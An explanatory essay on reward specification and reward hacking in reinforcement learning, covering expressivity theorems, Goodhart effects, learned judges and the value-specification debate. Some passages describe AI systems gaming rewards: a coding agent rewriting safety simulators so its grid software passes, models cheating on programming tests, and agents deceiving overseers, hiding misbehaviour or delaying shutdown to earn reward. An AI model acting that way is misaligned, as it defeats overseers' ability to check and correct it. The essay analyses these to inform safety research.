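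The designer could settle for rewarding left pulls. If each left pull earns 1 and γ is 0.9, left-left earns 10, left-right 5.3, right-left 4.7 and right-right 0. The highest-scoring policy, left-left, is one of the two good ones. But the other, right-right, scores lowest, so training would push an agent away from it and towards the mixtures.

A better solution is to include the agent's last action in the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats it. Left-left and right-right then each earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the mixtures earn nothing. The reward function is still one line of code, but someone had to realise that the last action mattered. Abel, Barreto and others published this kind of fix in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022). *Rewarding Behaviors* describes a more general algorithm that converts a problem whose rewards depend on the past into an equivalent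 one with Markov rewards. But adding memory can greatly increase the number of states the agent must learn about, by up to a million times if it has ten possible actions and must remember the last six.

How much these examples matter depends on what we require of a reward function. If the designer only wants one particular policy to score highest, some Markov reward will always achieve this, provided the policy needs no memory or randomness. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* but call it trivial, because the designer can reward the agent for doing whatever that policy would do. They think a reward function should also rank the other policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one.

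Bowling and colleagues are wary of defining goals by behaviour, because if the goal is to follow a certain policy, the agent doesn't have to work anything out. They also reject one type of counterexample from the earlier work, in which a good and a bad policy differ only in a room that the agent never enters. The two policies lead to identical histories, so neither can be better under a goal about what happens.

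### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. For each policy in a set of acceptable ones, it calculates how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for the near misses, policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's return is the sum of its discounted visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward, so requiring one policy to have a higher return than another gives a linear inequality. A standard solver then looks for rewards that give every acceptable policy the same return and beat the near misses by as much as possible. If the largest possible margin is zero, as in the two-room example, no Markov reward function meets these conditions.

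They ran this on random tasks in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no reward function that could express them, and the proportion of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures also occur outside contrived examples, although real designers don't choose their tasks at random.

In another experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a flag without slipping into a fire. The researchers chose two very cautious policies as acceptable, and the algorithm found a reward function for them. An agent trained with it soon learned one of the two. The usual reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, expressed a slightly different goal, and an agent trained with it settled on slightly different behaviour.

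The algorithm needs to know the environment, and some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the building can list the rooms with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them, but the list would be wrong in a different building. They prove that no ordinary reward function can express such an instruction in every environment, because it concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. Requirements to avoid irreversible side effects are often of this type, and they are most useful in places the designer hasn't seen.

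### Several objectives

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and harm to several groups of people and animals, so they argue that its reward should be a vector with one entry for each. Silver and colleagues had already answered that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and they prefer a general method to specialized ones. Vamplew and colleagues reply that vectors are more general, since a scalar is a vector with one entry.

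A weighted sum cannot always favour a balanced compromise. Suppose a taxi can drive recklessly, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for safety, crawl along, scoring 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or drive sensibly, scoring 4 on both. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the three styles score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weights make the taxi drive sensibly. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, if the states stay the same, one Markov reward can replace several only when the designer's ranking amounts to a weighted sum. The simplest form of Silver and Sutton's fitness reward has the same limitation. The user's complaints can change its weights, but no choice of weights can express the goal "improve whichever measure is worst".

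However, a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The taxi could track both scores and receive the lower one as its reward at the end of each trip. Reckless driving and crawling would then each earn 0, and sensible driving would earn 4. This rule takes one line of code, and it supports Silver and colleagues' claim, provided that the state records enough to compute both scores.

Caution about risk works the same way. The earlier proposal for a cautious agent gives wealth w a utility of 1 − e^(−αw). With α at 1, the first dollar adds 0.63 to the agent's utility and the second adds only 0.23, so the right reward for a dollar depends on how many the agent already has. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward based only on the agent's gains can't express this attitude, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. Without discounting, including the agent's wealth in the state solves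 the problem.

Memory doesn't help when a goal sets a limit on an average. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that problems are often easiest to specify this way, with one reward to maximise and others that restrict what the agent may do. Suppose a delivery van should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A delivers 50 parcels and uses 8 litres. Plan B delivers 90 parcels but uses 12 litres, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose that each morning a coin flip decides whether the van follows its plan or drives a light route that delivers 20 parcels and uses 4 litres. Plan A then averages 35 parcels and 6 litres, and plan B averages 55 parcels and 8 litres. B is now better because it delivers more and stays within the limit, so the coin flip has reversed the preference, which independence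 forbids.

The best way to stay within the limit is to follow plan B three days out of four and the light route on the other, which averages 72.5 parcels. A designer might try to produce this behaviour by subtracting a fuel penalty from the reward. If the penalty is less than 8.75 parcels per litre, the agent follows plan B every day and breaks the limit. If it is more, the agent always takes the light route. At exactly 8.75 the two tie, and the agent has no reason to mix them three to one. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow, since companies and governments routinely set limits on averages.

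Goals that put safety strictly first cause less trouble. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that two numbers are enough when preferences violate continuity because one outcome is infinitely bad. The agent compares plans by their probability of staying safe and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. A single policy without randomness is still best from every starting point, which is not always true of goals with limits on averages.

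Taken literally, though, such a goal would keep a car in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that it suits only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon. They add that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. An agent that has learned about each objective can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and it can report which trade-off led to a bad decision. It can also notice an unfamiliar trade-off and ask for help. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

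These are good reasons to use vectors, but they don't answer Byrnes's objection that an agent can game the measured signals. The plan to lock the user in a gym scored best on all three signals, so an agent that kept the signals separate would choose it too. The designer would have to add an entry for the user's freedom and measure it well. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman agent might deceive the people overseeing it.

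### Values without a common measure

A vector reward still needs a rule for choosing between its entries, and for some values there may be no such rule. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise this objection in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't be greater overall. There may likewise be no overall ranking between happiness and justice, or between a walk on the beach and breakfast. Completeness requires every such pair to be ranked or judged equal, so anyone who writes a reward function has ruled out values that can't be compared.

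Treating incomparable options as equal so that an agent can act has consequences that people don't accept. Suppose a city can't decide between a fairer housing plan and one that would make its residents happier. If the two were exactly equal, saving one dollar on the fairer plan would make it the better choice, but most people would still be undecided. A reward function would favor one plan anyway, perhaps because of the dollar, when the city might have wanted the agent to leave the choice to its residents.

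Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep reward, but they ask designers to know what they give up by using it and to consider other ways of describing goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare several, including constraints, temporal logic (which can express conditions such as "first this, then that") and short programs that compute rewards. Many can express more than a Markov reward can, but Markov rewards make planning and learning easier to compute.

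Abel and Ho also distinguish a reward function from its meaning, which they take to be the ranking of policies it produces. Different reward functions can produce the same ranking, and even similar ones can rank policies differently. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might add a reward for beating the previous day's time. The best strategy is then to slow down and speed up repeatedly, unless the runner also adds the right penalty for getting slower, in which case the best strategy stays the same as before.

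### What existence leaves open

None of these theorems concerns whether the reward function is simple. A win-or-loss reward for chess and a reward that lists the right move for every position can both make perfect play the best policy, but only the first fits in a few lines. Abel and Ho remark that the length of a goal's description has been largely absent from this research.

A proof that a reward function exists does not tell the designer what that function is. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient method for constructing one, but its input is the designer's preferences, which the designer finds hard to state. The algorithm in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* takes the set of acceptable policies as its input. An environment with 100 states and ten actions has 10¹⁰⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state, too many to go through one by one. Vamplew and colleagues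 point out that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help anyone write a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

Even a reward function that is short, known and correct may not give the agent its goal, as happened in CoinRun.

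## Whether a nearly right reward survives strong optimisation

Suppose an agent does adopt its reward function as its goal, and that function differs slightly from what the designer wants. How much the difference matters depends partly on how hard the agent optimises. Exam results usually reflect how well students know a subject, until so much depends on them that students start to cheat. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

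Below, the "true reward" is the function that would express exactly what the designer wants, and the "proxy" is the function the agent maximises.

### Proxies that can't be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. Ties are allowed, so two policies can have the same expected proxy return even if they differ in ways the designer cares about.

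In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, as long as the robot only decides which rooms to clean. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. Rounding the values can also make a reward hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will wrongly prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen.

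Even the good proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and cleans nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The reward for the attic and bedroom is higher under the first policy (0.6 against 0.5), but the owner, who values the kitchen as much as the attic, prefers the second (1.5 against 0.6).

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy reward is hackable, meaning that a change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions ranks them all as equal. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. If the two functions weight things differently, the agent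 can do slightly more of one thing and less of another, so that one return rises while the other falls. The result still holds when the agent can choose only from policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

If the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until it ranks two policies as equal, and stopping before it reverses their order. However, this proxy may not be much simpler than the true reward. In a world with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a reward function could rank only one pair of the four non-random policies as equal without ranking all four as equal.

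The definition is strict enough that a hackable proxy can be harmless. Any policy that maximises the reward for the attic and bedroom still cleans at least two of the three rooms. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because it ranks a robot that solves climate change below one that does the dishes, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change. The theorem does rule out any guarantee that a reward for a narrow task will never conflict with our broader values, but it doesn't measure how harmful a conflict would be.

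### Why performance can rise and then fall

A hypothetical AI tutor has up to ten hours a week to split between teaching new material and drilling past exam papers. An hour of teaching adds 2 units of understanding and 1 exam mark, while an hour of drilling adds 1 unit of understanding and 2 marks. The designer wants the student to understand the material but rewards the tutor for exam marks.

The tutor starts with no hours of teaching or drilling. Training changes its timetable in the direction that raises marks fastest, adding two hours of drilling for each hour of teaching. Marks and understanding rise together until the week is full, when the student has 16.7 marks and 13.3 units of understanding. From then on, the tutor can raise marks only by replacing teaching with drilling. Once it only drills, marks have risen to 20 and understanding has fallen to 10.

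Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing can happen in any finite environment. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Each policy is then a point in space, and the possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the angle between two reward functions measures how much they differ. The angle between the tutor's marks and the designer's aim is about 37°.

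If the angle is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true return at first. But when training reaches the edge of the shape, it has to continue along the edge, and this new direction may lower the true return. Further optimisation leads to more edges and more changes of direction, and the true return may start to fall after any of them.

Understanding doesn't have to fall. If an hour of teaching added 1 unit of understanding and an hour of drilling added 1.5, the angle would be only about 7°, and understanding would keep rising after the week was full, from 13.3 to 15.

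To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. Performance on the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That is often enough to worry about, but we can't apply the figure directly to real projects, where designers choose their proxies deliberately and agents have far more ways to behave.

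They also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer first has to estimate the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

"Distance" and "length" refer to the space of policies. While the tutor's week fills, each unit of distance adds 2.24 marks, which is also the length of the proxy. Once the tutor has to swap teaching for drilling, each unit adds only 0.71. With θ at 37°, sin θ is about 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. Because 0.71 is below this threshold, training stops when the week is full, and the 13.3 units of understanding are preserved.

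The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it can stop too early. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In the second version of the tutor, a designer who knew only that the angle was at most 37° would stop at 13.3, although 15 was possible. Karwowski and colleagues found that stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

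The guarantee also depends on the estimate of the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the result can be as bad as if training had never stopped early. A designer might estimate the angle by asking experts to judge some of the agent's behaviour, but this requires information about the true reward beyond what the proxy provides. So early stopping can make an imperfect reward safer to use, but it also makes the agent less capable.

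### Means treated as ends

Reward functions are often slightly wrong because they reward progress as well as results. Designers include rewards for progress because an agent rewarded only for finishing a task may never learn to finish it.

Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while holding a useful tool earns 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the tool forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, while finishing immediately is worth 1, so the best policy is never to finish. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the tool forever would be worth 0.5, and the agent would do the task. A bonus that is harmless for a short-sighted agent can therefore stop one that plans far ahead from ever finishing its task.

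Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this mistake conflation. A proxy r̂ conflates reward with value if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, V is the value of a state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. A state that is only a means to something else has a high value but little or no reward of its own. Because β is above 0, the proxy rewards the agent for being in such a state.

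Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, which it can leave with only a small probability ε at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1, and reaches the goal, where it receives a large reward M, before returning to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state, receiving −1 at each step.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1%. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The value of the intermediate state is about 97 higher than that of the common state, because the goal is only one step away. If β is 0.05, the proxy reward there is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9. The agent can then earn a proxy reward of 3.9 per step by staying in the intermediate state, compared with about 1 by completing rounds, so it stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.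 With these numbers, a β just over 0.02 is enough to cause this.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to this worst outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't return to the rewarding states often but can easily stay in or revisit a state that is merely useful.

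Real agents have made the same kind of mistake. The burning boat in CoastRunners circled because its designers rewarded it for hitting targets that were meant to lead it round the course. An agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its destination, and learned to circle it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a reward fitted to people's choices stayed at the top of a ladder that it only needed to climb on the way to a key.

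Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the AI gets reward for each short success and gets no more once the patient is cured, its best policy may be to repeat the first exercise indefinitely. Similarly, an agent rewarded for taking steps towards shutting itself down could have a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

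Designers who write the reward by hand can avoid this in two ways. They can reward only the final result, which works for chess. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, points out that a chess player cares about the queen only as a means of winning, so the reward for every unfinished position can be 0. Designers can also subtract reward when the agent loses or uses up what it gained earlier. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policies are better. In the tool example, the designer could add 0.99 when the agent picks up the tool, subtract 0.01 for each later step it holds the tool, and subtract 1 when it finishes. These amounts add up to zero after discounting, whether the agent hoards or finishes, so only the reward for the task affects its choice.

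This method requires the designer to know which rewards are for a means to the goal rather than for the goal itself. Rewards learned from people's choices are harder to correct, because someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream might like the taste or might only want to be healthy.

### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in a second paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, how much a designer would have to specify to make a reward safe to give an extremely capable agent. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, which they call consequentialist. The designer fixes the reward in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and finds the policy that maximises it.

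Their definition of catastrophe compares two robots. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to increase that reward, which is probably terrible for everyone else. They assume the second result is much worse than the first, and count an outcome as catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold between the two.

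For example, suppose a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down parts of itself when sensors detect danger. The agent loosens the sensor limits so that there are fewer shutdowns, and rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now looks more reliable but is at risk of a major blackout. An incompetent agent would be safer because nobody would accept its code.

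The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(v‖u)

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is the average true value that results from maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far apart v and u are. A capable agent that tried to achieve a given outcome would have some probability of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest such probability for any outcome is p.

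The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, the agent may have to go through about a million of its favourites before finding an achievable one. So roughly the top million outcomes in the proxy's ranking have to be safe, not just the top few.

With v at 0.5 and u at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. A reward function of 500 characters contains at most 4,000 bits, so it could be safe only if p were at least one in a thousand. If p were one in a billion, the designer would need at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. That is far more than any simple reward function contains, but small by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger amounts for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has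 measured either factor for a real task, so the theorem doesn't establish how much information would be needed in practice.

It also makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one blackout is bad would learn nothing about other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that the number of groups would still be huge if each group were about as hard to achieve as a single outcome in it. But a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" might be achievable in almost any environment. In that case p would be close to 1, and the minimum would shrink to a few bits. The result is most convincing where good outcomes have little in common that the designer can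 describe.

Another theorem concerns weaker agents. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy, and vary the proxy's weight relative to this penalty. They prove what they call Goldilocks' law, that even a tiny amount of information about the true reward allows some proxy to improve on the starting policy, provided the optimisation is weak enough and some of the equally promising starting policies are better than others. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation to allow, and the improvement could be very small.

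Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an agent also limits its usefulness, and see continually correcting the reward as a possible alternative. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A better genie would have asked whether he meant food too. Silver and Sutton also plan to keep correcting the reward, so a theorem about fixed rewards doesn't refute their plan. The theorem also doesn't cover a trained agent whose network no longer changes and which may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave both cases for later research.

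### Whether gaming also limits capability

If strong optimisation spoils nearly right rewards, it should also spoil the rewards that developers use to make agents useful. A commenter on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* therefore hoped that companies would have to solve reward gaming on the way to very capable agents, and that alignment would benefit. The commenter leaned towards this view in 2025 because new language models had begun to cheat at programming tasks.

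Byrnes expects developers to fix that kind of cheating without any new ideas. He argues that if training can teach a model that correct answers are good, it can also teach the model that flagrant lying and cheating are bad, since people can give feedback on both. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because customers complain about code that doesn't work. But bad work that nobody discovers doesn't stop a company from making money, so hidden failures remain after visible ones are fixed. Neither kind of failure stops agents from becoming more capable.

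He also thinks developers can avoid gameable measures altogether by waiting for results before they press a reward button, an idea he develops in a separate essay, *Reward button alignment*. The owner of his billion-dollar agent would spend a year checking for fraud before pressing the button, and could undo the training if the work later proved bad. The owner would not need expertise in the task, since people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

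The commenter replies that such checks are slow and expensive, and that involving people removes most of the benefit of automation. To go far beyond human experts, an agent would need an automatic grader that resists gaming, which is also what alignment researchers want. The commenter adds that "make a billion dollars without any funny business" has as many loopholes as the rewards Byrnes criticises.

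Byrnes accepts that the button wouldn't give the agent good goals. He also accepts that waiting makes rewards rare, so the method needs an agent that can learn from rare rewards in a complicated world. He considers this a capability problem that researchers will have to solve anyway to reach general intelligence.

The optimistic argument gives a good reason to expect progress against reward gaming wherever customers or developers eventually notice bad work. Until agents can learn well from rare rewards, developers need quicker measures of success and will have to make them harder to game. But the argument doesn't show that their solutions will work on failures nobody can detect, because an agent trained on the lies its overseers catch may just learn which lies go unnoticed.

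Byrnes's reply shows that developers could make agents much more capable without a general solution to gaming, but not that they won't find one, or that fixing visible failures does nothing to reduce hidden ones. Researchers could test the last point by planting loopholes in training tasks and penalising an agent for using some of them but not others. If the agent also stopped using the unpenalised loopholes, that would support the commenter's view, at least for agents that can't tell which loopholes the researchers are watching.

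## Whether a learned judge can replace a written reward

If a safe reward function needs more information than a person can write down, a designer could let a neural network learn it. Silver and Sutton want a network to build their rewards, and developers already use learned judges to train language models on tasks such as medical advice, where no short program can check an answer. Some people go further and argue that a model trained on human text has already learned what people value, so the reward function can be "ask the model whether this is good", and specifying a goal is now the easy part.

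### Learning a reward from choices

In the older way to build a judge, people choose between pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model on these choices and then use it to tune the language model, as Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues explain in *SEAL*. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model is a network that gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually assume that people choose between answers according to the formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices between objects:

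P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by reducing −log P for each choice.

Suppose the network scores A at 1 and B at 0.5, which gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. If the rater chooses A, the rule raises A's score and lowers B's by 0.38 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the scores become 1.38 and 0.12, and the predicted chance rises to 78%. If the rater chooses B, the scores move by 0.62 in the other direction, because the prediction was further off. In a real network, each correction also shifts the scores of similar answers, so the model can judge answers that nobody has rated.

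The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave them all the same, so a high score means "better than the alternatives", not "good".

In the second stage, the language model writes answers and typically gets this reward:

reward = r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely receives a penalty of 0.69. The penalty makes the model less likely to move towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

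### Grading against written principles

A language model can also do the grading itself, following written instructions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this method to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which used one fixed set of principles for every task. Developers now often write a separate rubric for each question, with a weight for each criterion. The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the reward is

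(weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / sum of all weights

For example, a rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for recommending fluids and 4 for not stating a dangerous dose. An answer that explains when to see a doctor but doesn't recommend fluids or state a dangerous dose earns (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. A blank answer earns 4/12 = 0.33, because it contains no dangerous dose.

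A rubric shows the designer which features earn reward, while an ordinary reward model gives scores without reasons. But someone still has to think of the criteria, and the judge has to apply them correctly.

### What choices leave open

The pairwise formula treats people's mistakes as random, so if raters consistently fall for confident answers, the reward model will learn to reward confidence. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that even a cleverer method couldn't work out both people's biases and their values from behaviour alone.

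A person can be described as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If a father loses to his daughter at chess, he may have wanted to win and played badly, or he may have lost on purpose.

Three extreme explanations fit any person's behaviour. The person might be perfectly rational and get a reward of 1 for doing what they do. They might get a reward of −1 for doing what they do and be perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst action. Or they might want nothing and act from fixed habit. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

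Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Each of the three extreme explanations needs only a program for the person's behaviour plus a few lines. A program for the person's real values and biases must also generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. It is probably longer, because it also has to record how strong each bias is. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it barely changes the length, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

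Mindermann and Armstrong argue informally that the real explanation is longer, and they present this as a conjecture. Their other results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. These results imply that learning values requires what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake, but not that it is hopeless.

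In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate. We call this a bias because we assume that nobody's enjoyment of chocolate depends on their social security number. The pairwise formula rests on a different assumption, that people are right on average. A designer could also assume that people's considered statements reveal more about their values than their hasty choices do.

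People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. A language model can learn them from text, because people write about their regrets and temptations as well as their actions. Treating what people write as evidence of what they value is itself a normative assumption, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but learning from text does make the assumptions much easier to supply.

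### Values as the easy part

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that capable agents will have to learn their reward functions. He imagines writing one for a machine that maximises paperclips. If the function takes camera images as its input, a paperclip stops counting once it leaves the picture, so the machine has a reason to keep its camera on the paperclips it has. If the function instead uses the machine's internal model of the world, the designer has to know in advance how a superintelligence will represent paperclips. The function could also break whenever the machine learned a better representation.

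In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. A reward model is often just a small layer on top of a language model, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what the reward model needs. A judge can treat anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas an agent has to explore. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and Millidge thinks adults rarely mistake bad situations for good ones.

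Critics dispute some of these comparisons. Voters disagree about which presidents were good. It can be extremely hard to check that a piece of software has no security holes, or that a plan will do more good than harm. A proof is unusually easy to check because a reader can verify it one step at a time. The plans of an agent much more capable than its judge would probably be more like the software than the proof.

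In 2023, Matthew Barnett used the success of language models to challenge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long warned about badly specified goals. Soares had written in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", even if the program matched its makers' intentions poorly. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, someone wishes for their mother to get further away from a burning building, without specifying that she should be alive and unhurt.

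In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett points out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and can judge whether an outcome is good about as reliably as an average person. He considers GPT-4 more useful for this than an AI that understands human values but might lie about them or stay silent, because a programmer can call GPT-4 and use its answer. He argues that MIRI once expected two difficulties, specifying human values and getting an AI to care about them, and that the first now looks much easier. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

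### Knowing and wanting

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the hard part is getting human values into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values matters because it makes this harder. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be useful parts, but they don't solve the main problem.

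Barnett objected that he had explicitly said MIRI never doubted that an AI would understand people. He is mostly addressing whether a designer can express the goal, while Yudkowsky is addressing whether the agent will adopt it.

Another defender of MIRI's position explained why getting an AI to adopt human values might be harder than getting it to understand them. Training an AI to forecast well will correct its false beliefs about economics, because those beliefs lead to bad forecasts, but an AI can forecast just as well without caring about people. Opponents answered that developers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad forecasts. This is true as long as developers notice the bad behaviour. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues, like Yudkowsky, that the main obstacle isn't AIs misunderstanding what their supervisors want.

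A better model of the world makes every goal easier to represent, including the wrong ones. So even if an agent understands ethics, training may not be more likely to find the intended goal than some other goal that earns the same reward.

One sceptic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random number and asking whoever answers. Phoning a stranger also takes only a few lines of code, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model inside the agent could judge every plan using everything the agent knows. This is a good reply if the agent's planner uses the judge to evaluate plans before acting, much as LeCun's planner would use its hard-wired costs. If the judge only supplies rewards during training, the agent may still learn some other goal.

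Byrnes thinks a learned judge that sees only the agent's behaviour has the same weakness as any other behaviourist reward. If developers reward an agent for reporting its own misbehaviour, he expects it to learn to confess to things it hasn't done. If the judge rewards only confessions backed by proof, the agent could keep misbehaving in small ways to have something to report, while hiding anything serious.

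### A short instruction and a very large model

The instruction "ask the model whether this is good" fits in a few lines of code, but the reward function also includes the model. One of the judges described below has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 54 gigabytes, about 100 times the 500 megabytes that a safe reward required in the earlier example. Most of that information is about subjects such as grammar, history and programming, so the judge's size doesn't show that it contains enough information about what its designer wants.

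A learned judge is a simple reward in that the designer adds very little to an existing model. But the designer also accepts whatever that model has learned, including its mistakes. Using a different model changes the reward function even if the instructions stay the same. Mahmoud and colleagues gave several judges the same medical rubrics and answers, and used the majority view of three stronger models as the reference. By that standard, one judge wrongly credited 4.8% of the criteria and another 37.1%.

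Small tests can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On all 54 projects, it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

### Judges under pressure

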